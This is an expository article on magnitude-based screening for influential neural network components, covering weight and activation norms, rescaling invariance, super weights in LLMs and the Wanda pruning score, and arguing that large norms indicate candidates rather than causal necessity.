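# Magnitude-based screening for influential components in neural networks, and why large norms do not establish causal necessity

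## What magnitude screening measures and what necessity means

Magnitude screening looks for the important parts of a neural network by ranking them by size. The size may be that of a part's weights, its activations (the numbers it produces when the network runs), or the change a layer makes to its input. Researchers who prune networks, shrinking them by deleting parts, delete from the bottom of the ranking, while those in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find out how a trained network produces its behaviour, start their search at the top. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, states the premise both groups rely on, which is that elements with larger numerical values often exert greater influence on the computation.

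The direct test of whether a part of a network matters is to remove it and see whether anything breaks. Ranking parts by size does not involve this test, and how well the ranking predicts its result is an empirical question. Here, "component" means any part of a network that can be removed on its own: a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a channel, a learned feature or a whole layer.

### The parts of a transformer

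Most of the recent evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream. Every later layer adds its output to the stream, so that at any depth, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put it, the stream is simply the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. One layer performs this update:

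new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

An attention head moves information from one token to another. It computes a weight for each token it can draw on, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, multiplies that average by its own output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can subtract one head's output without changing the outputs of the others in that layer.

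An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", often called a "feed-forward network") handles each token separately. Each neuron *j* in the layer has a vector of input weights *k*ⱼ and a vector of output weights *v*ⱼ. Its activation is *s*ⱼ = φ(*x*·*k*ⱼ), where *x* is the layer's input and φ is a nonlinear function, and it adds *s*ⱼ*v*ⱼ to the stream. A neuron's size can therefore mean the length of its input weights, the length of its output weights, its activation, or the length of what it adds to the stream, and a neuron can be large by one of these measures and small by another. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, instead use "neuron" for any single coordinate of any component's output.

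Before a layer takes its input from the stream, a normalization step rescales it. The common modern form is RMSNorm, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write as

RMSNorm(*z*) = *G* *z* / *r*(*z*), with *r*(*z*) = √(mean of the squared coordinates of *z*)

where *G* is a learned scale for each coordinate. LayerNorm, which RMSNorm simplifies, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates beforehand and adds a learned bias. Under either rule, doubling every number in the stream leaves the normalized vector as it was. The length of a component's output thus counts only in relation to the rest of the stream, and a vector of norm 5 is a large addition to a stream of norm 10 and a negligible one to a stream of norm 500.

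After the last layer, a final normalization and the unembedding matrix turn the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the model's next-token probabilities.

### Norms and screens

A norm measures the size of a vector as a single number. The most common choice is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the vector (3, 4), it is 5. The L1 norm adds the absolute values and gives 7, while the L∞ norm takes the largest absolute value and gives 4. The choice of norm can change how components rank, because a vector with one large entry can have a higher L∞ norm but a lower L1 norm than a vector with many moderate entries.

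A magnitude screen scores each component by magnitude and keeps those above a threshold, or the top *k*. Zhang and colleagues' survey groups these screens by what they measure. Weight scores require no data. Activation scores depend on the sample of inputs used, called the screening inputs. Distance scores compare two vectors, such as the residual stream before and after a layer, or at one layer on two contrasting inputs. None of the three alters the network's computation.

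### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

In ablation, the researcher alters the network by replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the input. The researcher then lets every later layer recompute and compares the result with the intact run. Zero ablation uses zero as the replacement, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs. Other variants take the value from a different input or optimize it. If the behaviour fails when the component's contribution is removed, the component is causally necessary for that behaviour. McGrath and colleagues remark that degraded performance after ablation seems a reasonable definition of importance, though their own experiments complicate it.

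Necessity in this sense depends on the behaviour being tested. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an automated system for interpretability research, reports an example in Pythia-1B, a small open language model. The model reads that a person holds a false belief, then answers a question about either the facts or the person's belief. Zeroing one attention head cut accuracy on the belief question from 0.86 to 0.34. Accuracy on the factual question remained at 0.71, and perplexity on general text (a measure of prediction error) rose only slightly, from 7.96 to 8.05. Zeroing a different set of three heads cut accuracy on the factual question from 0.78 to 0.21, while accuracy on the belief question rose to 1.00. Those three heads were therefore necessary for the factual question but hindered performance on the belief question.

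Necessity also depends on the inputs. A head that affects the model's output only on French text will look unnecessary if it is ablated on English text.

Whether a component appears necessary can depend on the value that replaces its output. Suppose a component adds the same vector to the residual stream on every input, and later layers depend on that constant. Zero ablation removes the vector, and the behaviour collapses. Mean ablation replaces the vector with itself, so nothing changes. The two results are consistent, because the network needs the constant even though the component transmits no information about the input. Calling the component "necessary" without further detail leaves it unclear which of these was found.

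Finally, necessity depends on what counts as failure. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution using a numerical metric, such as the difference between the log probabilities of a right and a wrong next token, averaged over a stated distribution of prompts. Ablation then yields a graded effect, and the researcher chooses how large that effect must be to count as failure.

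A component's contribution is sufficient for a behaviour if supplying it produces the behaviour when the rest of the relevant signal is missing. Causal tracing, which the survey by Zhang and colleagues describes in detail, tests something close to this. The researcher adds noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicts "Seattle", then restores one internal state at a time from a clean run and measures how much of the lost probability returns. A head can be sufficient without being necessary, as when two heads supply the same fact and one copy is enough, or necessary without being sufficient, as when the answer depends on both heads together.

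### Why anyone screens

Ablation answers the question researchers have, so the only reason to use another method is the amount of computation it takes. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, calculated this for VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 convolutional feature maps (a feature map is the output of one filter across the image). Exact ranking by ablation takes one evaluation on the training data for each remaining map. They did this once, for a version of the network they had adapted to recognize bird species. It is impractical as a routine step in pruning, because removing half the maps one by one, with a fresh ranking after each removal, would take about 6.7 million evaluations. Finding the best set of maps to keep by exhaustive search would mean comparing 2 to the power of 4,224 sets. Sajjad and colleagues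 make the same point about groups of neurons, where trying every combination is an NP-hard problem and all the workarounds are approximations.

Intervening on every component takes even more computation in language models. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, and intervening on each one requires its own forward pass. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of passes. Faster hardware has not removed the problem. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed exact interventions on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model, and found that 2,416 of them took about 16 seconds per layer. A layer in that model has as many as 14,336 neurons to test.

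By comparison, computing a weight norm takes very little compute, because the weights are already in memory and no input is necessary. Computing activation norms requires one forward pass per screening input, and that pass yields the activations of every component at once. The compute saved grows with the number of components.

### What size leaves out

One formula connects the cheap scores with the expensive test. Let *F* be the output of interest, say the logit of the correct token, let *a* be a component's activation, and let *b* be the value that replaces it. A first-order Taylor expansion gives the drop in the output:

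*F*(*a*) − *F*(*b*) ≈ *g* · (*a* − *b*)

Here *g* is the gradient of *F* with respect to the activation, taken at *a*. If *a* is a vector, the right-hand side is a dot product, so the drop is approximately the distance between *a* and *b* times the sensitivity, which is the change in output per unit of movement in the direction of (*a* − *b*). Molchanov and colleagues derived their pruning criterion from the case *b* = 0, and gradient-based scores of this kind are now the main alternative to magnitude.

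An activation norm measures the length of *a*, which is one of the two factors only under zero ablation. For any other baseline *b*, the relevant length is that of (*a* − *b*). The component with the constant output is the extreme case, since its norm may be huge while its distance from its own mean is zero. A weight norm is a less direct measure, because the activation also depends on the input.

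In a simple example, a stream has two coordinates, and the output is three times the second. Component A adds (10, 0) to the stream, and component B adds (0, 1).

| Component | Norm | Sensitivity | Drop under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A magnitude screen ranks A above B by a factor of ten, but ablating A leaves the output unchanged, while ablating B reduces it from 3 to 0. Changing the norm does not fix the ranking, since L1, L2 and L∞ all give 10 for A and 1 for B.

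The formula is a straight-line approximation that works well for small changes, and removing a component is seldom a small change. Adding RMSNorm to the example (with *G* set to 1) shows how large the error can be. The stream (10, 1) now has a divisor of about 7.1, so the output is 3/7.1, or 0.42. Zeroing A shrinks the divisor to about 0.71, and the output rises to 4.24. The first-order formula, evaluated in the intact network, predicts a rise of only 0.42, but the true rise is 3.82. A therefore has a large effect, but it is not necessary, because the output went up when A was removed. For this reason analysts often hold the divisor at its value from the intact run, as McGrath and colleagues do when they measure what each layer contributes directly to the logits. The contributions then add up linearly, but the measurement ignores each component's effect on the divisor.

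### Two errors and two claims

A screen can produce a false positive by listing a component that the behaviour does not need, like A, or a false negative by missing one that it does need, like B. False positives are easier to find, because a researcher who ablates everything on the shortlist will rule them out and waste only a few runs. A false negative never reaches the shortlist, so nobody ablates it, and the study ends with an explanation that is incomplete without any sign that it is. Kramár and colleagues, who screen with gradients, check the top of the list by intervening on it, then also intervene on random subsets of the rest to put a statistical bound on what they may have missed. The same precaution would work just as well for a magnitude screen.

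Magnitude screening is best described as a way to find candidate components. Wang and colleagues call it suitable for initial screening but warn that a large magnitude does not establish that a component is necessary. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues likewise treat it as a first pass before more rigorous verification.

*Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026), a paper on small language models, makes the stronger claim that activation norms "directly relate to component importance". By the formula above, that would follow if sensitivity were about the same for every component, because ranking components by size would then give the same order as ranking them by their effect under zero ablation, at least to first order. We cannot tell from the norms alone whether sensitivity is roughly uniform in a real network.

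## Weight norms

Weight norms are the simplest magnitude scores because they don't depend on any particular input. The score for a single weight *w* is its absolute value, |*w*|. To score a larger component, a researcher chooses which of its weights to include, combines them into one vector, and takes the vector's norm.

### Scores for weights, filters and heads

For a neuron, a researcher may score the input weights, the output weights or both together. In image networks the usual unit is the filter, a block of weights that slides across the image. A filter that reads 64 channels through a 3-by-3 window has 576 weights. Researchers commonly score a filter by the L1 or L2 norm of its weights. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) showed that the two norms usually rank the filters within a layer almost identically. In one layer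 of the image classifier VGG-16, the same eight filters have the smallest L1 norms and the smallest L2 norms. In a layer of ResNet-18, another image classifier, five of the eight match.

The ranking is only useful if the norms differ enough to tell filters apart. In a layer with norms of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.01, the last filter is a clear candidate for removal, but no filter stands out when the norms are 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. Huang and colleagues found layers with similarly close norms in real networks. They explained this by finding that a trained filter's weights look roughly like random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The L2 norm of *d* such draws averages about σ√*d*, with a standard deviation of about 0.71σ. For 576 weights the average is 24σ, so a typical filter's norm is within about 3% of its layer's average, which is a weak basis for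 choosing which filters to delete.

An attention head has four weight matrices: query, key, value (*V*) and output (*O*). The query and key matrices determine each token's weight in the head's average, and *V* produces the vectors being averaged. If *m* is the weighted average of the head's inputs, the head adds *OVm* to the residual stream. To score the head, a researcher can take the Frobenius norm (the L2 norm of all the entries in a matrix) of the four matrices together, of *O* alone, or of the product *OV*. These scores can disagree. Heads are a standard unit in pruning, and *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) lists them with filters, channels and whole layers among the structures that pruning methods delete.

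### Magnitude and curvature in network pruning

Cheng and colleagues trace pruning research back to 1988. One of the best-known early methods, Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun and colleagues published in 1990, does not rank weights by size alone. It starts from a difficulty with the first-order formula for the effect of removal. At the end of training the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the formula predicts that removing any single weight changes almost nothing. The next term in the Taylor expansion gives a more informative estimate:

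rise in loss ≈ ½ *H* *w*²

Here *H* is the curvature, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Suppose one weight has size 2 and curvature 0.01, while another has size 0.1 and curvature 10. Removing the first raises the loss by about 0.02, and removing the second by about 0.05, although the first is twenty times larger.

*Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning* (Li, Sattar and colleagues, 2020) compares magnitude pruning, which ranks weights by *w*², with Optimal Brain Damage, which ranks them by *Hw*², where *H* is the curvature for each weight. The two methods agree when every weight has the same curvature, but curvature can differ greatly between weights, and magnitude pruning ignores it.

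Magnitude pruning is still widely used, often in an iterative form that follows 2015 work by Han and colleagues. The researcher trains the network, ranks the weights by absolute value, sets the smallest to zero, and repeats until the network is as sparse as required. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses this procedure, deleting a nearly constant fraction of the surviving weights in each round. Researchers generally retrain the surviving weights afterwards, as Cheng and colleagues note.

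Retraining makes the results hard to interpret as evidence about necessity. If a pruned network regains its accuracy, some network without the deleted weights can do the task. The original network may still have depended on those weights, because retraining has changed all the others. Pruning without retraining is a better test. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) summarizes 2023 results by Jaiswal and colleagues, who could remove the smallest 30–50% of the weights of pretrained transformers before performance collapsed. This is good evidence that the small weights are dispensable as a group, but it provides little evidence about the largest weights, where a researcher looking for important components would start.

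### Why training might make size informative

The best argument for trusting large weights comes from weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes size. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PathProx*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

total = loss + (λ/2) × (sum of all squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under gradient descent with step size η, the penalty multiplies every weight by (1 − λη) at each step. If the loss does not depend on a weight, nothing offsets this shrinkage. With λη = 0.0001, such a weight loses about 63% of its size in 10,000 steps. A weight that is still large after long training has presumably stayed large because the loss gradient kept pushing it back up.

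The argument is exact at a global minimum of the total, meaning the loss plus the penalty. Setting a weight *w* to zero would reduce the penalty by λ*w*²/2, so it must raise the loss by at least that much, or the total would fall below its minimum. Every nonzero weight is therefore necessary to some degree, and the guaranteed increase in loss from removing it grows with the square of its size.

The guarantee is very weak. If λ is 0.0001 and the weight is 1.2, removing the weight must raise the loss by at least 0.00007, an amount too small to notice. This is only a lower limit, so removing a much smaller weight may do far more damage. The guarantee also assumes a true minimum, and real training stops short of one. Yang and colleagues show that for ReLU neurons (whose activation is the input when positive and zero otherwise), weight decay is equivalent to a penalty that favours solutions in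 which many neurons have vanished. They add that ordinary gradient descent seldom reaches such solutions, so a trained network can retain neurons that the penalty should have removed.

According to *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), gradient updates tend to lengthen a neuron's weight vector while weight decay shortens it, and over time the norm settles where the two effects cancel. The settled norm therefore depends partly on the size of the updates, which is a different quantity from the damage caused by removing the neuron.

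### One function, many sets of norms

A more basic objection is that the same network function can have many different sets of weight norms. For example, a ReLU neuron with input weights (3, 4) and output weight 0.1 has an activation of 7 on the input (1, 1), so it contributes 0.7. If we divide the input weights by 10 and multiply the output weight by 10, the activation becomes 0.7, the output weight becomes 1, and the contribution is still 0.7. This change reduces the norm of the input weights from 5 to 0.5 but leaves the neuron's contribution the same on every input, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

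Suppose a second neuron in the layer has input weights (1, 1), with a norm of 1.4. The first neuron ranks above the second by input norm before the rescaling and below it afterwards. Ablating either neuron has the same effect in both networks, so the rescaling changes the ranking without changing whether either neuron is necessary.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, state the general rule that multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its output weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. Many current language models replace ReLU with smoother functions that do not have this property, but they often use gated MLP layers, whose weights can be rescaled in a similar way. A gated layer computes two projections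 of its input, passes the first through the nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the second. Scaling the second projection by 10 and the output weights by 1/10 leaves the layer's output unchanged.

This rescaling does not change the curvature score of Optimal Brain Damage. When the first neuron's input weights shrink by a factor of 10, the output becomes 10 times more sensitive to each of them. The curvature of the loss, *H*, rises by a factor of 100 while *w*² falls by the same factor, so *Hw*² stays the same. Li and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression. If a researcher converts a feature from kilometres to metres, its values grow by a factor of 1,000 and its fitted weight shrinks by the same factor. The magnitude score *w*² falls by a factor of a million, but removing the feature increases the loss by exactly the same amount as before. In two-layer ReLU networks,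 they also find settings in which a group of weights became more important while becoming smaller, and magnitude pruning failed badly.

#### Attention heads

The value and output matrices of an attention head can also be rescaled without changing the head's output, whatever the activation function. The head applies *V* and then *O*, with only a weighted average in between, so multiplying *V* by 4 and dividing *O* by 4 leaves *OV* unchanged. If the norms of *V* and *O* were 8 and 2, they become 32 and 0.5, and the norm of the two matrices taken together rises from about 8.2 to about 32. More generally, *V* can be multiplied by any invertible matrix *M* and *O* by its inverse, since (*OM*⁻¹)(*MV*) = *OV*.

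Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, considered training a network of successive linear layers with a penalty on the weights of every second layer. Multiplying the unpenalized layers by a number α > 1 and dividing the penalized layers by α lowers the penalty without changing the network's function. A large enough α brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making any additional weight zero.

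#### Batch normalization

Their second case is batch normalization, a step that many image networks apply after a convolution. For each channel, it subtracts the mean of the filter's outputs over a batch of data, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ, and adds a learned constant β. Suppose a filter produces 2, 4 and 6 on three inputs. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the normalized values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A filter with weights 10 times larger produces 20, 40 and 60, which normalize to the same values. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the filter's norm does not affect what the rest of the network receives. Ye and colleagues point out that an optimizer could in principle shrink such a filter almost to nothing without harming the network's predictions.

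Ye and colleagues prune by γ, the batch-normalization scale, because it always multiplies a normalized quantity, which makes its size easier to compare across layers. Their method penalizes γ during training until some channels reach γ = 0. Such a channel has the same output on every input, so they fold this constant into the next layer and delete the channel. This amounts to mean ablation, since a constant output equals its mean. The size of γ is still not fully reliable, because if the next layer has no batch normalization, γ and β can grow while that layer's weights shrink to compensate. Ye and colleagues also concede that their approach still lacks a strong theoretical guarantee.

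Transformers allow a similar rescaling at each normalization step. Multiplying a coordinate of the learned scale *G* in RMSNorm by 10 and dividing all the weights applied to that coordinate by 10 changes the input norms but not the function the network computes.

### The product of the norms

One response is to use a score that rescaling does not change, such as the norm of a neuron's input weights times the norm of its output weights. The table gives three versions of the neuron with input weights (3, 4), all of which compute the same function.

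| Input weights | Input norm | Output norm | Product | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 25.01 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| (0.42, 0.57) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Weight decay favours the last version because it has the smallest sum of squares. More generally, among all the weights that represent a given function, those with the smallest sum of squares have equal input and output norms at every homogeneous neuron, meaning every neuron that allows this rescaling. Yang and colleagues call this the Neural Balance Theorem. If the two norms differed at some neuron, rescaling it would reduce the sum of squares without changing the function. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) gives the same proof and adds the condition that the penalty does not apply to biases. Under strong weight decay and long enough training, the input norm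 alone should be close to the square root of the product of the two norms, and ranking neurons by either would give the same order. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments by Kunin and colleagues in which trained networks showed this balance.

A comparable result holds for attention heads. Subramanian and colleagues cite an identity for any two matrices that a network multiplies together, such as a head's value matrix *V* and output matrix *O*. Among all pairs with the same product, the minimum of half the sum of their squared norms equals the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly the product stretches vectors in different directions. At that minimum, *V* and *O* have equal norms, which depend only on the product *OV*.

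The reply answers the rescaling objection for neurons and heads if the researcher uses the product or if training has come close to balance. It fails for filters before batch normalization, because a filter's norm can change without requiring any change after the filter. Weight decay has no balanced point to move these filters towards, and their norms depend on the equilibrium between updates and decay.

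Yang and colleagues show that the product caps how much the neuron's output can change for a given change in its input. If the neuron has no bias, its contribution can therefore be no longer than the product times the length of the input. A small product rules out a large contribution on inputs of ordinary size, but a large product does not guarantee one. For example, the neuron with weights (3, 4) contributes nothing on the input (4, −3), because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. Even when a neuron adds a long vector to the stream, the logits may barely change.

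*Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) used a product score of this kind as one of several rules for choosing which neuron to delete. The best results came from deleting the neuron that leaves the smallest residual in a least-squares fit. This rule accounts for how well the remaining neurons can compensate for the deletion, which a single neuron's norm cannot measure.

Gonon and colleagues use paths to bound the effect of deleting a single weight. The value of a path is the product of the weights along it from the input to the output. In every version of the neuron, the two paths have values 0.3 and 0.4 (3 × 0.1 and 4 × 0.1 in the first version). Deleting the first input weight removes the path with value 0.3. By their theorem, the output then changes by at most 0.3 times the largest input coordinate (or times 1, if that is larger). On the input (1, 1), the output falls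 from 0.7 to 0.4, which is the largest change the theorem allows. The theorem covers networks with pooling and skip connections but not attention, so it does not apply to transformers.

### Super weights

Rescaling shows that norms could mislead, but not how often they do in networks trained in practice. The most dramatic evidence from such networks comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that zeroing a single weight in Llama-7B, out of about seven billion, stops the model from producing coherent text. They call this a super weight and found between one and six in each of the models they list.

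#### Finding them from activation spikes

Yu and colleagues did not find these weights by ranking weights. Every super weight they report is in the output matrix *W* of an MLP layer, usually an early one. If *x* is the vector that enters this matrix and *y* the vector that leaves it, then each output coordinate is a sum:

*y*ⱼ = *W*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + *W*ⱼ₂*x*₂ + …

When one input *x*ₖ and its weight *W*ⱼₖ are both far larger than the other values, their product dominates the sum, so *y*ⱼ ≈ *W*ⱼₖ*x*ₖ, and the positions of the input and output spikes identify the weight. The researcher runs a single prompt, records the largest input and output of this matrix in every layer, and looks for a layer where both spike. In Llama-7B this happens in layer 2 (counting from zero). The input spikes at coordinate 7003 and the output at coordinate 3968, so the candidate is the weight in row 3968 and column 7003. The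 output spike is a massive activation, one of a few values that far exceed the rest and hardly vary with the prompt. The researcher then zeroes the candidate weight and repeats the search until the large activations have mostly disappeared.

#### Comparison with 7,000 other large weights

The super weight in Llama-7B is unusually large but not the largest weight in the model. To test whether size explained its importance, Yu and colleagues kept it and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger. They also zeroed the super weight while restoring the massive activation it normally produces. Accuracy in the table is the average over seven standard tests, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

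| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other largest weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed, activation restored | 50.09% | 720.57 |

Removing one weight halved accuracy, while removing 7,000 weights of comparable or greater size reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Both interventions were on the same model, so differences between models cannot explain the result. This is strong evidence against treating a weight's size as a measure of its importance.

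Size is easier to defend as a way to draw up a shortlist of weights to test. A researcher who ablated the 7,001 largest weights one at a time would have found the super weight, along with thousands of false positives. Yu and colleagues also examined SqueezeLLM, a compression method that stores the most extreme 0.05% of weights at higher precision, and found that this set consistently included the super weights.

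Restoring the activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight acts partly through that activation and partly in other ways. Without the super weight, the model assigns much more probability to common words and punctuation. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with probability 81.4%. With the weight set to zero, the model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

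#### Replication in other models

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten models. In five of them, they zeroed the weights at coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity in OLMo-1B, a small open model, rose from 13.09 to 47,951, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. How necessary the weights appear therefore depends on the measure, since a model that can no longer write coherent text may still rank the correct answer above the other three.

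In the other five models, they instead zeroed the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices. Perplexity changed by at most 0.04, and accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Absolute weight size does not explain why the results differ between models. The largest weights are about 1.20 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing the Qwen weights did no measurable harm.

However, no model in the two groups received both treatments. The five models in the second group may have super weights that the ranking missed, or they may have none. Subramanian and colleagues did not search these models for activation spikes, which could have distinguished the two possibilities. The experiment shows that the largest weights in a model can be unnecessary, but not that an activation search would have done better in those models. The paper is also inconsistent about the source of the OLMo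 coordinates. According to the methods section, they were chosen by magnitude, but the results table attributes them to Yu and colleagues. If the methods section is right, ranking by size did find critical weights in OLMo. The comparison within Llama-7B does not have these problems.

Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the spikes depend on the prompt by running 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text through OLMo-1B (the paper's introduction gives 20, but its methods and results give 1,000). Nine weight positions were associated with the largest spikes in every sample, and 58 appeared at least once. The published list for this model has only two super weights. A consistent spike is therefore a reason to test a weight, but the removal experiment covered only two weights.

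#### Training and freezing large weights

The same paper also tests training only large weights. Training just the 4,096 highest-ranked positions in OLMo-1B reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy from a baseline of 60.65% to 26.30%. Training 4,096 random positions in the MLP output matrices raised accuracy from the same baseline to 64.18%, though in a single run. The highest-ranked set may well include the model's few true super weights, and changes to those alone could account for the drop, so the result does not establish that large weights as a class are fragile.

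LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns an update to add to them. Subramanian and colleagues located the 1,000 largest entries in a trained update to the attention matrices, then trained with those positions frozen. Average accuracy over three runs on OLMo-1B was 62.77%, against 62.72% without freezing. On OLMo-7B it was 64.09% against 65.07%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The largest entries were therefore not needed for successful fine-tuning. But the rest of the update could adapt to the frozen positions during training, which it could not do if the entries were deleted afterwards. The experiment therefore does not test whether a finished update depends on its largest entries.

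#### False alarms from activation spikes

Locating weights by activation spikes also produces false positives. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post that was not peer reviewed, Wesel (2025) applied the method to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel MLPs called experts. All the models had spikes that pointed to candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel zeroed the candidates. Its three super weights were in experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical. Some of the other spikes appeared on the single demonstration prompt but disappeared when Wesel averaged activations over 100 varied prompts.

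## Activation statistics

An activation score summarizes a component's outputs on the screening inputs as a single number. The same calculation works for neurons, attention heads, channels and learned features, but the choice of statistic can change how components rank.

### What each statistic rewards

Suppose three neurons produce the following activations on four tokens.

| Neuron | Activations | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum | Share of zeros | L2 norm |
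|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 8 |
| Q | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 | 75% | 10 |
| R | 6, −6, 6, −6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0% | 12 |

The mean is high when a component is steadily active in one direction, so P ranks first. R's mean is zero because its positive and negative values cancel, which averaging absolute values would avoid. The maximum is high when a component spikes, even if it rarely does, so Q ranks first. It depends on a single token, so a different sample of text can change it completely.

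The share of zero activations can be used to choose which components to remove. A neuron that usually outputs zero looks dispensable, so Q would be removed first, even though it also has the largest spike. The score suits ReLU neurons, which output exact zeros, while smoother activation functions need a cutoff for "near zero". *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier pruning methods that used the share of zeros or the mean activation.

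The standard deviation and the L2 norm both put R first here, but they answer different questions. One identity connects them:

(L2 norm)² ÷ number of tokens = mean² + (standard deviation)²

For Q, 100 ÷ 4 = 25, which equals 6.25 + 18.75. The left side is the activation's average squared distance from zero, and the squared standard deviation is its average squared distance from its mean. The norm therefore measures how far zero ablation moves a neuron, and the standard deviation measures how far mean ablation moves it. P's norm of 8 is close to Q's, but mean ablation of P changes nothing.

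For a component that outputs a vector, such as an attention head, the usual score is the L2 norm of its output at each token, averaged over tokens.

### Wanda

The best-known activation score for individual weights comes from Wanda, a pruning method that Sun and colleagues designed for language models, where pruning by weight size alone had worked badly. The score for the weight that connects input *j* to output *i* of a layer is

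score = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*X*ⱼ‖

where ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is the L2 norm of input *j* over all the screening tokens. Suppose an output is the sum of two terms, 0.2 × 50 and 1 × 1, which makes 11. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, 0.2, and the output falls to 1. Wanda gives the two weights scores of 10 and 1, deletes the other one, and leaves an output of 10.

Dettmers and colleagues (2022), cited by Sun and colleagues, found that in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few input coordinates, which they called outlier features, are about 100 times larger than typical ones. A small weight that multiplies an outlier feature can contribute more than a large weight that multiplies an ordinary coordinate.

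Wanda's score also measures the exact effect of removing a single weight on its layer's output. Deleting *W*ᵢⱼ changes output *i* by *W*ᵢⱼ*X*ⱼ on each token, so the squared changes sum to *W*ᵢⱼ²‖*X*ⱼ‖², the square of the score. Sun and colleagues point out that this is Optimal Brain Damage applied to one layer at a time, with the layer's output in place of the model's loss. The score does not measure how much the rest of the model depends on that output.

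The method also avoids the rescaling problem with weight norms. Multiplying an input by 10 and dividing the weights that read it by 10 leaves every product the same. Multiplying all the weights into one output by 10 raises their scores by the same factor, but their order does not change because Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output.

To prune a model, Sun and colleagues ran 128 sequences of web text through it and deleted the lowest-scoring half of the weights into each output, working from the first layer to the last. They did not retrain the model afterward. SparseGPT, the strongest earlier method, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletions.

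| LLaMA-7B with half its weights deleted | Perplexity | Accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 5.68 | 59.99% |
| Weight magnitude | 17.29 | 46.94% |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 54.21% |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 54.94% |

Wanda nearly matched SparseGPT, and computing its scores took about half a second instead of 203 seconds.

Wanda differs from ordinary magnitude pruning in both its score and the set of weights it compares, and Sun and colleagues tested these differences separately. When both methods ranked weights across a whole layer, perplexity was 17.29 for magnitude and 7.95 for Wanda, so the score accounts for most of the improvement. When the comparison was limited to weights that share an input, which all have the same ‖*X*ⱼ‖, the two methods produced the same ranking and a perplexity of 8.86. Weight size is therefore a reasonable guide among weights that share an input. It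 is unreliable mainly when inputs differ in scale, and grouping weights by input avoids much of the damage without recording any activations.

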